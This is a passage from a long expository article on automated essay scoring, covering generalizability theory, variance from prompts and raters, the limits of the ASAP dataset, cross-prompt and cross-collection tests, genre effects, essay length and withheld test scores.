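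The test of Gaudeau's research plan will be whether the program's confidence falls on essays that human raters disagree about. Gaudeau intends to use ELLIPSE, which has two or three ratings per essay, and acknowledges that so few ratings limit what a program can learn about differences between raters. Because ELLIPSE draws its pairs of raters from a pool, a program trained to predict "the first rater's" score would learn a mixture of the pool's scoring habits unless the training data also identified who gave each rating.

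Other areas of language technology have taken this idea further. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task on learning from disagreement, compares a system's prediction for each person with the rating that person gave. If three people rate a text 1, 3 and 5, a system that predicts 3 for everyone and one that predicts 2, 3 and 4 both get the mean right, but the first is off by 1.33 points per person on average and the second by 0.67.

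In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of such systems on a large collection of datasets. The systems were generally better at predicting people who tended to agree with others. If essay-scoring programs behave the same way, they will be least accurate for the dissenting raters, whose views the separate ratings were meant to preserve.

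## The number of writing prompts

Raters can disagree only about the essay they read, and a different prompt would have produced a different essay. If the state had asked its eighth-graders for a letter about school uniforms instead of computers, some would have written better and others worse, and even perfect raters would have ranked them differently. This limits what one essay can reveal about a student, whoever marks it. A scoring program might also have judged the letters about uniforms less accurately, which limits how far a benchmark result applies to a new prompt.

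### Variance from students, prompts and raters

Classical test theory puts everything that makes a score inaccurate into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in 1972, splits the error by source. Robert Brennan of American College Testing, a US testing company, explains it with an invented study of writing. In Brennan (1992), *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, every student writes on several prompts and every rater scores every essay. For student p, prompt t and rater r, the variance of a single score has seven parts:

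Var(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(r) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(tr) + σ²(ptr)

| Part | What varies | Value in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(p) | Students' averages over all prompts and raters | 0.25 |
| σ²(t) | Difficulty of the prompts | 0.06 |
| σ²(r) | Severity of the raters | 0.02 |
| σ²(pt) | Students' order from one prompt to another | 0.15 |
| σ²(pr) | Students' order from one rater to another | 0.04 |
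| σ²(tr) | Raters' severity from one prompt to another | 0.00 |
| σ²(ptr) | Everything else, including random error | 0.12 |

The investigator wants to know each student's average over all the prompts and raters she would accept. This is the universe score, the counterpart of the true score in classical theory, and its variance is σ²(p). If she only wants to rank students, a hard prompt or a severe rater does no harm as long as everyone gets the same one. The parts that matter are those that change the students' order. With nₜ prompts and nᵣ raters, the counterpart of reliability is the generalizability coefficient:

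G = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(ptr)/(nₜnᵣ)]

For one prompt and one rater, G is 0.25/0.56, or 0.45.

Two raters who read the same essays would agree much better than that. A student who happens to do well on this prompt gets high scores from both raters, so σ²(pt) raises their agreement. By a formula in Brennan's later *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), their correlation is about (0.25 + 0.15)/0.56, or 0.71. That is close to the average human–human QWK of 0.754 on ASAP, yet the same scores have a reliability of only 0.45 as measures of how well the students write.

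An essay's true score therefore depends partly on how well the prompt happened to suit the student. A program that reached Uto's ceilings for scoring essays could still be a poor measure of students' writing ability. In the invented study, if a program gave every essay its true score, its scores would correlate with the students' universe scores at √(0.25/0.40), or 0.79. Nobody can calculate this correlation for ASAP, because the dataset doesn't record any student answering two prompts.

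### Twelve texts from each pupil

Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, collected the kind of data that ASAP lacks. They had 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 write up to twelve texts each, three in each of four genres. Student teachers, usually three per text, scored each text by comparing it with an average text on the same prompt, which counted as 100. A text twice as good got 200.

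| Source of variance | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Pupils | 10 |
| Pupils' order from one prompt to another within a genre | 19 |
| Pupils' order from one genre to another | 4 |
| Difficulty of genres | 11 |
| Difficulty of prompts within a genre | 2 |
| Differences between raters on the same prompt | 18 |
| Everything else, including random error | 36 |

Only a tenth of the variance came from lasting differences between pupils, even though three raters together had an estimated reliability between 0.73 and 0.86 on each prompt, which Bouwer and colleagues call "quite satisfactory".

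The pupils' order changed even between similar prompts. Three of the prompts asked for persuasive letters to companies about promotional campaigns: one to a supermarket about collecting toys, one to a petrol station about tickets to a musical, and one to a chocolate company about a music CD. In the student teachers' scores for these letters, changes in the pupils' order accounted for 23 percent of the variance, and consistent differences between pupils accounted for 15 percent. When experienced teachers scored the same letters, the figures were 30 and 18 percent.

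Some of that change may come from pupils having good and bad days, because they wrote the three texts in each genre on three different occasions and the design can't separate the occasion from the prompt. The 2 percent for prompt difficulty is also nearly meaningless, because raters compared each text with an average text on the same prompt, which pulled every prompt's average toward 100.

Other studies found similar results. In *Generalizability of writing scores*, Schoonen (2005) had five raters score four essays from each of 89 sixth-graders. Prompts generally contributed more to the variance than raters did, though the size of both effects depended on the trait and on whether scoring was holistic. In *Generalizability of Student Writing across Multiple Tasks*, 77 percent of the error variance came from differences in the same person's scores across assignments. A 2009 meta-analysis by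 Huang, which Bouwer and colleagues cite, estimated that changes in people's rank order from task to task accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance scores.

In *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, pairs of readers scored 214 pieces of coursework by older students, and their scores correlated at 0.70. But the average of a student's two pieces had a reliability of only 0.54, which implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the scores on the two pieces. The study gives 0.54 as a conservative estimate because the two assignments were not meant to be equivalent.

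Measuring writing quality reliably may take many more texts for children who struggle with writing. *Assessing the Writing Achievement of Young Struggling Writers* studied 137 second- and third-graders who wrote four compositions each, and estimated that a reliable measure would take 11. The children had all scored in the bottom quarter on a story-writing test, so they differed less from one another than children in a normal class would, which raises the estimate.

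### A second prompt or a second rater

A testing program that can pay for two readings per student can either have two raters read one essay, or set two prompts and have a different rater read each essay. The table gives G for several such designs, calculated from Brennan's invented values and from the Dutch shares. The Dutch figures assume that both texts belong to the same genre.

| Design | Invented study | Dutch pupils |
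|---|---|---|
| One essay, one rater | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| One essay, two raters | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Two essays, one rater each | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| One essay, unlimited raters | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Two essays, two raters each | 0.68 | 0.31 |

A second rater on the same essay halves σ²(pr) and σ²(ptr) but not σ²(pt), while a second essay on a new prompt, read by a new rater, halves all three. For the same number of readings, a second prompt is therefore never worse than a second rater, and it is better whenever students' order changes between prompts. If the same rater reads both essays, σ²(pr) is not halved, and the second prompt is better only if σ²(pt) is larger than σ²(pr). Brennan reports that σ²(pt) is quite large in almost all published performance assessments, while the parts that involve raters are often small. In his example, a Californian science test, G is 0.73 with five tasks and three raters,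 and 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater, which takes fewer readings.

A second prompt requires another session of writing from each student, and that is often the main constraint. Software can reduce the work of scoring the extra essays, but a single program that scores all of a student's work is still one rater. If it consistently underrates that student's style, adding prompts won't correct the error.

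Judging students against a pass mark takes more texts and raters than ranking them, because a hard prompt or a severe rater can make a student fail. Variance from prompt difficulty and rater severity therefore also counts as error. Bouwer and colleagues estimate that ranking students with a coefficient of about 0.70 takes 12 texts and two raters, while judging them against a fixed standard takes 24 texts and three raters.

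All of this assumes that changes in students' rank order from prompt to prompt are error. A school that cared only about letters about computers could treat skill at that one prompt as what it wants to measure. In Brennan's example, σ²(pt) would then count as real variance between students, and the reliability of one essay with one rater would rise from 0.45 to 0.71. Bouwer and colleagues mention researchers who go further and hold that writing ability always depends on the task. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can't claim that a score on one essay describes a student's writing in general.

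### The eight ASAP prompts as a sample

NPCR, the stronger of the two programs in Uto's ASAP comparison, has QWKs from 0.750 to 0.858 on the eight prompts. Papers usually report only the mean, 0.817. The standard deviation is 0.047, and if the eight prompts are a random sample of the prompts that testing programs might set, one can calculate two intervals from it:

mean over many prompts: 0.817 ± 2.36 × 0.047 / √8, or about 0.78 to 0.86

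next prompt: 0.817 ± 2.36 × 0.047 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 0.70 to 0.93

For a sample of eight prompts, the multiplier 2.36 gives 95 percent intervals. The narrower interval is for NPCR's average QWK over many prompts like these. The wider one is for its QWK on a single new prompt, which is what a state that has just written a prompt would want to know. The low end of the wider interval is right at the commonly used minimum of 0.70.

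More essays on the same prompts would hardly narrow either interval. With 1,500 to 1,800 essays on a prompt, a different sample of students would change a QWK of this size by only about 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.047 comes from real differences between prompts. ASAP's 12,978 essays cover only eight prompts. Estimating the mean to within 0.02 would take about 24.

Differences in rater noise don't explain the spread. Dividing each QWK by Uto's ceiling for that prompt gives values from 0.79 on prompt 2 to 0.94 on prompt 1, with a standard deviation of 0.053, slightly more than before. (The division is rough, because NPCR's reference scores differ slightly from those behind Uto's ceilings.)

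Comparisons between programs are more reliable than estimates of any one program's accuracy, because the programs are tested on the same prompts. NPCR beats Uto's BERT program on all eight prompts, by an average of 0.065, and the interval for the mean lead is about 0.04 to 0.09. Eight prompts are nearly enough to choose between the two, but far too few to know how accurate the chosen one will be on a new prompt.

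Even the interval from 0.70 to 0.93 is optimistic, because NPCR's developers trained the model separately on each of the eight prompts, using hundreds of scored essays on that prompt. The interval therefore applies to a new prompt only if someone has already scored hundreds of essays on it.

The prompts are also not a random sample, since they all came from a few American states' tests for grades 7, 8 or 10. Prompts 3 and 4 share a rubric, as do 5 and 6, so the sample contains fewer than eight independent cases. For more than a decade, researchers have kept the designs that do well on these prompts. Li and Ng ask whether existing programs have overfitted ASAP, meaning that they suit its peculiarities and would do worse on other data, and point out that hardly anyone has checked.

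### Prompts that the program has not seen

Researchers usually run cross-prompt tests on ASAP by leaving one prompt out. They train on seven prompts, test on the eighth, and repeat until each has been the test prompt once. *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) uses this design, as does *Activations as Features* (2025), which looks inside language models for signs of essay quality that carry over between prompts.

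Different score scales make this harder. A program can't learn from both a 0 to 3 scale and a 0 to 60 scale unless the scores are converted to a common one. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts every score to a number between 0 and 1 when training on several prompts together. A prediction of 0.5 then means 7 on prompt 1 and 30 on prompt 8. But raters on one prompt may use the top half of the scale much more than raters on another. A program trained without scores from a prompt can't adjust for this, and may score every essay on that prompt too low or too high, which lowers QWK even if it ranks the essays well.

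*Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning* instead sorts holistic scores into four levels, from poor to excellent, which puts the prompts on a common scale. But merging score points can raise or lower QWK, as in the example with ten essays, so the paper's results are not comparable with those on the full scales.

The table gives recent results for programs with and without training on the test prompt. PERSUADE 2.0 is a collection of American students' argumentative essays on 15 prompts, and TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers.

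| Program | Essays | Trained on scored essays for the test prompt? | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPCR, as quoted by Uto | ASAP | Yes | 0.817 |
| Jin and colleagues | ASAP | Yes | 0.803 |
| Choi and colleagues | ASAP++, holistic scores | Yes, about 1,000 for most prompts | 0.781 |
| Language models given instructions, according to Choi and colleagues | ASAP++ | No, or a few examples | 0.5–0.6 |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *ArguLens*, measures of words and sentences | PERSUADE 2.0 | No | 0.759 |
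| The same, plus human labels for parts of the argument | PERSUADE 2.0 | No | 0.813 |
| *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) | TOEFL | No | 0.677–0.730 |

Subtracting one row from another does not show how much worse a program does on an unseen prompt, because none of these comparisons holds both the program and the essays constant, and the differences between the datasets are large. Li and Ng say that programs trained on one prompt often do considerably worse when applied to another, but the scores in the PERSUADE rows are about as high as the within-prompt results on ASAP.

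Wang and colleagues divided about 26,000 PERSUADE essays into five parts, keeping all the essays on a given prompt together, so each test used only prompts that were absent from training. Their program uses decision trees to combine 31 measurements, such as word count, the variety of vocabulary and the number of claims. The average QWK of 0.813 depends on people having labeled the claims, evidence, counterclaims and rebuttals in each essay. In use, a language model would have to do this labeling, and it gets about 83 percent of sentences right. Wang and colleagues call 0.813 a test of one component. The figure of 0.759 is a better guide to what the program could do with text alone.

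The 0.759 is also uncertain. The QWKs for the five parts had a standard deviation of 0.069, which gives an interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.85 for the mean. Each part probably mixes about three prompts, so QWK is likely to vary more between individual prompts than between parts. Mixing prompts can also raise QWK. If sixth-graders answered one prompt and twelfth-graders another, the pooled scores are more spread out than the scores on either prompt, so errors of the same size lower QWK less.

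The TOEFL results vary less between prompts. An open-weight model scored 12,100 essays on eight prompts, none of which was in its training data, and its QWK ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730. NPCR's range on ASAP was twice as wide, although it had trained on every prompt. The share of essays that the open-weight model put in the right band didn't differ significantly between prompts. It also didn't matter whether a test prompt was similar in theme to a training prompt, such as broad knowledge versus specialization and choosing school subjects. But these scores have just three bands (low, medium and high), which left less room for the model's errors to differ between prompts. On prompts 1 to 5, the model also put only 55 to 62 percent of the low-band essays in the right band.

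### What changes along with the prompt

All eight TOEFL prompts come from one exam and share the same type of task and scoring bands. On ASAP, leaving out a prompt often changes the genre and the rubric as well as the topic. Li and Ng object to the usual cross-prompt design for this reason. A program trained on persuasive essays may have learned that good essays have strong arguments, which is little use for scoring a story. If the rubrics also differ, an essay that deserves a high score under the training rubric may deserve a low one under the test rubric. They doubt whether the experiment makes sense, and the paper on *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of persuasive essays that they also scored, calls it a "rather strange setup".

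When a researcher tests on one ASAP prompt and trains on the other seven, the share of training essays in the test prompt's genre varies widely. With prompt 7, a narrative prompt, as the test, only 723 of the 11,409 training essays (6 percent) are narratives, all of them on prompt 8. With prompt 1 as the test, 16 percent of the training essays are arguments. With prompt 3, about 48 percent are responses to a source text, and those on prompt 4 were scored with the same rubric as the test essays. An average over the eight tests combines these very different situations, and a low result on prompt 7 could be due to the topic, the genre, the rubric or the age of the students.

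The objection is right about what one can conclude from a low result, but the design is still useful to a school that has scored only argument essays and then assigns a story, because the school should know how badly a scoring program might do. For a testing program that writes a new argument prompt every year under the same rubric, the test on ASAP is too pessimistic. Holding out prompts from a single-genre collection matches its situation much better, and both ICLE++ and PERSUADE allow this. ELLIPSE has 44 prompts, far more than ASAP, but only about 150 essays on each.

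Li and Ng also point out that most programs are never given the prompt or the rubric. If the new prompt asks whether to abolish capital punishment, the program has to tell persuasive arguments from weak ones on that subject, which it can't learn from essays about computers. Language models that score from instructions avoid this problem because they are given the prompt and rubric and have been trained on text about most subjects. Choi and colleagues' figure of 0.5 to 0.6 for such models is probably out of date, since Claude Fable 5.1 did much better in Rangel and Davalos's small test on ASAP 2.0.

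Marking a few essays on the new prompt may be a compromise that takes little work. Choi and colleagues trained a program on 32 scored essays per prompt, used another 32 to choose among versions of it, and also trained it on its own predictions for unscored essays on the same prompt. Its QWK, averaged over traits and prompts, was 91 percent of what the basic program achieved with the full training data.

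## Genres, writers and writing conditions

A testing agency would learn little about how well a program scores stories by adding a hundred prompts to ASAP if every prompt were for a letter to a newspaper. The students would write about many topics, but always to persuade strangers in a few hundred words.

Test specialists call it construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out part of the ability its makers want to measure. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, arises when scores differ because of something other than that ability. For example, if two students write equally well, one may still score higher on a writing test because they know more about computers.

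What counts as a fault in a test depends on the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Understanding a short story is irrelevant to a test of writing skill, but a test of writing about literature should measure it. Close agreement with raters can't reveal whether a test measures something irrelevant or omits something it should measure. As Perelman recounts in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, supporters of the first essay-scoring programs justified them by how well they replicated human scores, and this proved insufficient.

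### The four source-based prompts in ASAP

Perelman's most basic objection to the 2012 vendor study was that Shermis and Hamner never defined writing ability. He argued that half of the prompts did not measure it.

On prompts 3 and 4, a response earns the top score of 3 by showing that the student understands the complexities of the text. It has to answer the question, use both stated and implied information, and go beyond the literal meaning. The description of that score does not mention organization, style or grammar. For prompts 5 and 6, the training materials for raters describe the task as a reading test and include a different scale for writing tests. Perelman contrasts these prompts with the source-based questions in Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Raters of those questions also judge organization, argument and expression.

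Perelman's clearest example is Prompt 6, in which students read about a plan to let airships dock at the Empire State Building and describe the obstacles the builders faced. The scoring notes list eight obstacles, including flammable gases, violent air currents and laws that banned airships from the area. Perelman thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key words and their synonyms, even though his only programming class was in 1967, but such a program would not measure writing.

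The median engine did only slightly better on these four prompts, with an average QWK of 0.76 on prompts 3 to 6 and 0.73 on the other four. Perelman later wrote that the engines performed best on these prompts, as would be expected if keyword counting were enough. But on prompts 3 and 4 they fell well short of the estimate for a third human rater, and a list of key words is unlikely to capture a good answer about why a story ends as it does. Perelman's point about the construct doesn't depend on how well the engines did, since a task can be hard to score and still test reading.

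He also objected that most of the "essays" were paragraphs. Average lengths on prompts 3 to 7 ranged from 99 to 173 words, less than one double-spaced typed page. (Jin and colleagues give higher, rounded averages of 150 and 250 words for these prompts.) By his count, only prompts 1, 2 and 8 tested whether students could write more than a paragraph.

Even on those three, the paragraph breaks are missing, so e-rater's old five-paragraph check would fail every essay in the set. *ICLE++* reports that, in ASAP, an essay's score correlates at 0.647 with its number of sentences and at 0.636 with its number of sentences per paragraph. The similarity is consistent with the missing breaks, since the two measurements are nearly the same if every essay counts as one paragraph.

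The missing paragraph breaks probably make programs look worse, because the human raters would have seen the students' paragraphs and may have rewarded them. But they also mean that a high result on ASAP is no evidence that a program can judge how an essay develops from one paragraph to the next.

In a reasonable reply, Jaison Morgan, a senior manager of the project, told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for long pieces of student writing and had even tried international sources. Some pieces were shorter than the team wanted, but the states classed them as essays. Perelman answered that this showed only that at least one state out of fifty did so, and that the materials for prompts 5 and 6 expressly distinguished them from tests of writing.

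Including the prompts is justified because a state that pays people to mark thousands of short answers about airships has good reason to ask whether software could do it, and ASAP provides evidence on that question. This does not justify describing the results as evidence about writing ability. *Artificial Intelligence Scoring Engines* (2018), the Ohio review, treats scoring short answers and scoring writing as different jobs, because scoring short answers is mainly a matter of checking content and gives the program less text to work with.

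Researchers could report results on the source-based prompts separately from the other four. NPCR, which has an average QWK of 0.817 on ASAP, averages 0.83 on the source-based prompts and 0.81 on the others. The overall average is close to both, but the two group averages support different claims.

### What the main English collections contain

Li and Ng recommend that researchers test their programs on at least one public collection besides ASAP, preferably one whose writers were using a second language or had no time limit. Several are now available. *ASAP++* (2018) added scores for traits such as content and word choice to the ASAP essays. *DREsS* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains essays that undergraduates in South Korea wrote in class in 40 minutes. CLC-FCE consists of answers from a Cambridge exam for learners of English, and TOEFL11 consists of essays from the TOEFL exam.

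| Collection | Essays | Genre | Writers | Prompts | Raters | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 12,978 | Argument, narrative, response to a source text | US students, grades 7–10 | 8 | Two per essay | Holistic; traits on prompts 7 and 8 |
| ASAP++ | Same as ASAP | Same as ASAP | Same as ASAP | 8 | One for most essays | Traits, which differ by prompt |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 | Argument | Learners of English taking the TOEFL | 8 | Exam raters; only the final level is public | Holistic, in three levels |
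| CLC-FCE | About 1,240 exam scripts | Letters, reports, articles, stories, compositions | Learners of English taking a Cambridge exam | Several per exam paper | Exam raters | Holistic, with language errors marked |
| ICLE++ | 1,008 | Argument | University students learning English | 10 | Two, who settled differences by discussion | Holistic and ten traits |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | 25,996 | Argument, with or without a source text | US students, grades 6–12 | 15 | Two per essay | Holistic; parts of the argument labeled |
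| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | Argument based on source texts | US students, grades 6–10 | 7 | Two per essay | Holistic |
| ELLIPSE | About 6,480 | Argument | US students learning English, grades 8–12 | 29 (another count gives 44) | Two or three, from a pool | Holistic and six traits |
| DREsS (new essays) | 2,279 | Argument | Undergraduates in South Korea | 22 | One, the class instructor | Three traits and their sum |

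Argument is the most common genre in these benchmarks. Outside CLC-FCE, the only stories are the 2,292 that students wrote for ASAP's prompts 7 and 8, and the only short answers about a text are responses to its prompts 3 to 6. ASAP 2.0, which shares material with PERSUADE, meets Perelman's objection to the older source-based prompts because its essays are arguments, averaging 363 words, and raters judge the writing. However, it drops every other genre.

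None of the nine collections has lab reports, research papers based on sources the student found, work emails, or drafts students revised after a teacher's comments. They also have almost no tasks such as giving instructions or describing a route on a map, which Schoonen's study of sixth-graders included.

The writers also differ in ways that affect scoring. Li and Ng expect that most ASAP students were native speakers of English, although the dataset doesn't record this. Scoring programs are built for exams that many non-native speakers take, and these writers' typical errors vary with their first language. Li and Ng suggest that grammatical errors therefore matter less in ASAP, which may make it easier to score.

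PERSUADE is much better documented. Based on the counts in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025), about 9 percent of PERSUADE essays are by English learners and about 10 percent are by students with an identified disability. Researchers can therefore check whether a program scores these students too low, which a single QWK for the whole collection would not show.

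Yoo and colleagues criticize ASAP and ASAP++ for relying on raters who were not experts in teaching writing, and ASAP++ also for using some who were not native speakers. They used 11 college instructors for their own collection, but each instructor scored only his or her own students' essays. No essay had a second rating, so nobody can estimate the raters' error or calculate a ceiling or PRMSE. Yoo and colleagues report that the instructors' score distributions did not differ significantly, but two instructors with identical distributions could still disagree about every essay.

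They also write that low scores are scarce because instructors hesitate to give them for fear of discouraging students. This reluctance introduces construct-irrelevant variance into the reference scores, and a program that learned to reproduce it would have a higher QWK.

### Pupils who wrote in four genres

How much a collection loses by having only one genre depends on whether the same students do well in every genre. To test this, the Dutch study by Bouwer and colleagues had pupils write persuasive letters to companies, arguments to prepare for a class discussion, adventure stories for a school newspaper, and stories about their own experiences.

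Pupils' averages over an unlimited number of letters would correlate at about 0.71 with their averages over an unlimited number of adventure stories. This figure is 10/(10 + 4), because lasting differences between pupils account for 10 percent of the variance and changes in their order between genres account for 4 percent. Better letter writers usually tell better stories, but there are many exceptions.

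The same figure limits what a single-genre test can achieve. If a school wants to rank pupils by their writing in general, twelve texts and two raters give a generalizability coefficient of 0.71 when the texts cover all four genres and 0.58 when they all belong to one. Even an unlimited number of texts in one genre would only raise the coefficient to 0.71. These figures are rough, because the estimate of 4 percent is based on only 67 pupils and four genres and is therefore uncertain.

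The share attributed to differences in difficulty between genres, which would matter for a pass mark, is harder to interpret. If the stories used as the average for comparison happened to be weak, all the other stories would look good.

Genres also differ in how consistently pupils perform. Differences between pupils made up 24 percent of the variance in the student teachers' scores when pupils wrote about their own experiences, and 12 to 15 percent in the other genres. Three texts and three raters were enough to rank pupils on personal stories with a coefficient of 0.70, but the other genres needed at least five of each. Bouwer and colleagues suggest that at school children often describe their experiences and so have a settled way of doing it. They conclude that a test with only one genre can support claims only about that genre.

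Scoring programs also face the problem that good writing looks different in different genres. Crowhurst and Piché (1979, cited by Bouwer and colleagues) found that students wrote more complex sentences in arguments than in stories or descriptions. A program trained on arguments might learn to reward complex sentences and then misjudge a good story written in simpler ones. Human raters seem to need some adjustment for genre too. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) found that raters could use one set of sample texts to judge different tasks with the same reliability, at least when the texts belonged to the same genre.

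### From ASAP to essays by learners of English

Programs that do well on ASAP should also do well on other collections if they have learned to judge writing in general. *ICLE++* took three programs that had been among the best on ASAP and tested each on both collections. The figures are QWKs for holistic scores.

| Program | Test essays | ASAP | ICLE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier program by Uto and colleagues (2020) | Prompts seen in training | 0.760 | 0.399 |
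| Kumar and colleagues (2022) | Prompts seen in training | 0.685 | 0.307 |
| PMAES | Unseen prompts | 0.599 | 0.251 |

The researchers trained the programs from scratch on each collection, so nothing learned from ASAP carried over. The results therefore show that these designs suit ASAP much better than ICLE++.

Rater noise can't explain the gap between ICLE++ and ASAP. The two human raters of ICLE++ agreed with a QWK of 0.805, higher than the ASAP average of 0.754. About 90 percent of ICLE++ essays have scores between 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, which lowers QWK for errors of a given size, but this affects the raters' QWK too. The amount of training data probably explains part of the gap, since the programs were trained on about 800 essays for ICLE++ and about 7,800 for ASAP.

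The trait scores suggest that the programs judge persuasiveness poorly, and more data might not fix this. Persuasiveness had the strongest correlation with the overall score in ICLE++, at 0.72, and the human raters agreed on it at 0.711, but the programs reached only 0.08 to 0.20. They did somewhat better on sentence structure and vocabulary, with best results of 0.40 and 0.32.

Language models that score from instructions can score a new collection of essays without retraining. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, tuned their instructions on ASAP and then used them on ELLIPSE. A small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, had the same average QWK, 0.454, on both collections. But its QWK varied widely between ASAP prompts and was only 0.254 on prompt 1, which asks for an argument like those in ELLIPSE.

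Hou and colleagues then gave the model ten measurements of each essay, including its word, sentence and unique-word counts, and told it that higher values usually go with higher scores. Its QWK rose to 0.423 on prompt 1 but only to 0.468 on ELLIPSE. Most of these measurements rise with length, so the instructions partly told the model to reward long essays. GPT-4 with the same measurements reached 0.488 on ASAP and 0.345 on ELLIPSE. Both models are old, and stronger ones may behave differently.

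Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B reached a QWK of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, but only 0.32 on ELLIPSE and 0.41 on DREsS. When the instructions named only the traits and the scale, all five models in the experiment ranked in the same order on every collection. Results on one collection therefore predicted the best model on the others well, but predicted its QWK there poorly.

The best instructions also differed between the collections. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric raised its QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 on ASAP 2.0 but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE. Part of the gap in QWK between the collections comes from the type of score, because the models gave one overall score on ASAP 2.0 and six trait scores on ELLIPSE. Hou and colleagues used ELLIPSE's overall score, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.45, while an 8-billion-parameter model in the other study averaged 0.18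 on the traits.

Scored essays from elsewhere can still help as extra training data. When Yoo and colleagues trained a BERT model only on their Korean students' essays, its QWK for the total score was 0.471. Adding 6,515 older essays, nine-tenths of them from ASAP and ASAP++ with scores converted to the new rubric, raised it to 0.551.

The most direct test of transfer would be to train a program on ASAP's scores and apply it unchanged to learners' essays, but none of these experiments did this. A program that needs new scored essays for each new group of writers has not learned a general standard of good writing.

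### Essay length in timed writing

One reason for poor transfer may be that programs use essay length, which predicts scores better in some collections than in others. In a timed exam, fluent writers write more and students who can't think of arguments stop early, so length reflects several things that raters value. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, found an average correlation between length and score of 0.70 on the ASAP prompts and 0.59 on TOEFL11.

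They also showed how easily a program can benefit from this. Their simple network turns each word of an essay into a list of numbers and averages the lists, which largely removes length from the result. They then divided the total by the average length of essays on that prompt instead of the essay's own length. If the average is 350 words, a 700-word essay produces numbers twice as large as before, and a 175-word essay produces numbers half as large. This change raised the program's average QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, level with the best neural programs they compared it with. On TOEFL11, the program put 64 percent of essays at the right level with or without the change, compared with 67 percent for the best earlier program.

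Jeon and Strube take this as evidence that more complicated programs may also owe their ASAP results partly to length. Their table supports a weaker version of the claim. About 70 percent of the gain came from prompt 8, the one prompt on which length and score are only weakly related, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The average gain on the other seven prompts was 0.01. The same change barely improved a version built on XLNet, a pretrained language model, perhaps because XLNet could already pick up length by itself.

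According to *Beyond Essay Length* (2004), the 1999 version of ETS's e-rater explained little of the variance in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length alone predicted. A 2001 version explained significantly more. Few papers on ASAP compare their models with a length-only baseline, although this requires only a word count.

Some researchers have instead built length into their scoring programs. Chakravarty (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, noted that length correlates with score in ASAP and argued for using it as an indicator of quality for that data. He also assumed that every essay aims mainly to persuade, although six of the eight ASAP prompts ask for something else. His best program had an average QWK of 0.870 when trained on each prompt separately. That is very high, but it is hard to tell how well the program would score essays of equal length.

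*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* reports that highly trained raters gave longer texts higher scores even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Researchers still disagree about whether longer texts deserve the higher scores. Jeon and Strube call length irrelevant to writing proficiency, which goes too far when elaboration earns points under the rubric.

Most ICLE++ essays have between 500 and 600 words, so the dataset gives some indication of how well simple measurements predict scores when length hardly varies. Of 86 such measurements, the number of different words best predicts ASAP scores, with a correlation of 0.69. On ICLE++ the best predictor is a readability index calculated from word and sentence length, with a correlation of 0.31. These two measurements explain about 48 percent of the variance in scores on ASAP and 10 percent on ICLE++, respectively.

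The writers, raters and scales also differ between the two collections, so fixed length may not be the only cause. A cleaner test would use PERSUADE, which has enough essays to select several thousand of nearly equal length. Researchers could train a program on the whole collection, then compare its QWK with the human raters' QWK on the selected essays. Both would be lower than on the full collection because the scores would vary less. If the program's QWK fell much further, the program would have been relying on length more than the raters were.

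## Validation and test sets released without scores

The organizers of the ASAP competition divided the students' essays into a training file, a validation set and a test set. They published human scores for the 12,978 essays in the training file, but only the text of the others. Without those scores, outside researchers can't measure how well a program grades the validation and test essays. If the competition drew on the same 22,029 essays as the 2012 vendor study, up to about 9,000 essays have no public scores.

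Later results on ASAP therefore come from cross-validation on the training file. *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (Taghipour and Ng, 2016) sets out the usual way of dividing that file.

### Who holds the test scores

During a competition, the organizers have to keep the test scores secret so that entrants can't train on them. They grade the entries themselves, so each team learns how well its program did without seeing the scores.

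S-GRADES, the platform with fourteen scoring datasets, works the same way. On its website, the University of North Texas provides training and validation essays with human scores, and test essays without them. Researchers upload their program's predictions for grading. The program appears on the official leaderboard only if they have uploaded predictions for every dataset, which stops them from showing only the datasets on which it does well.

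Some withheld test scores may already be public. The ASAP test file in University of North Texas' *D_ASAP-AES* is about 2 megabytes, enough for perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 essays, whereas the vendor study tested on 4,343. The university needs scores to grade submissions, and the organizers never published the official test scores, so it probably took these essays from the scored training file. If so, anyone can find an essay's score by searching for its text in that file.

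Researchers who depend on somebody else's grading also see only the statistics the grader returns. They cannot calculate Uto's ceilings, which need both ratings of every essay, or check whether a program scores English learners too low. Each graded submission also reveals a little about the hidden scores. A team could change one predicted score, resubmit, and see whether its QWK went up, which is why competitions usually limit the number of entries.

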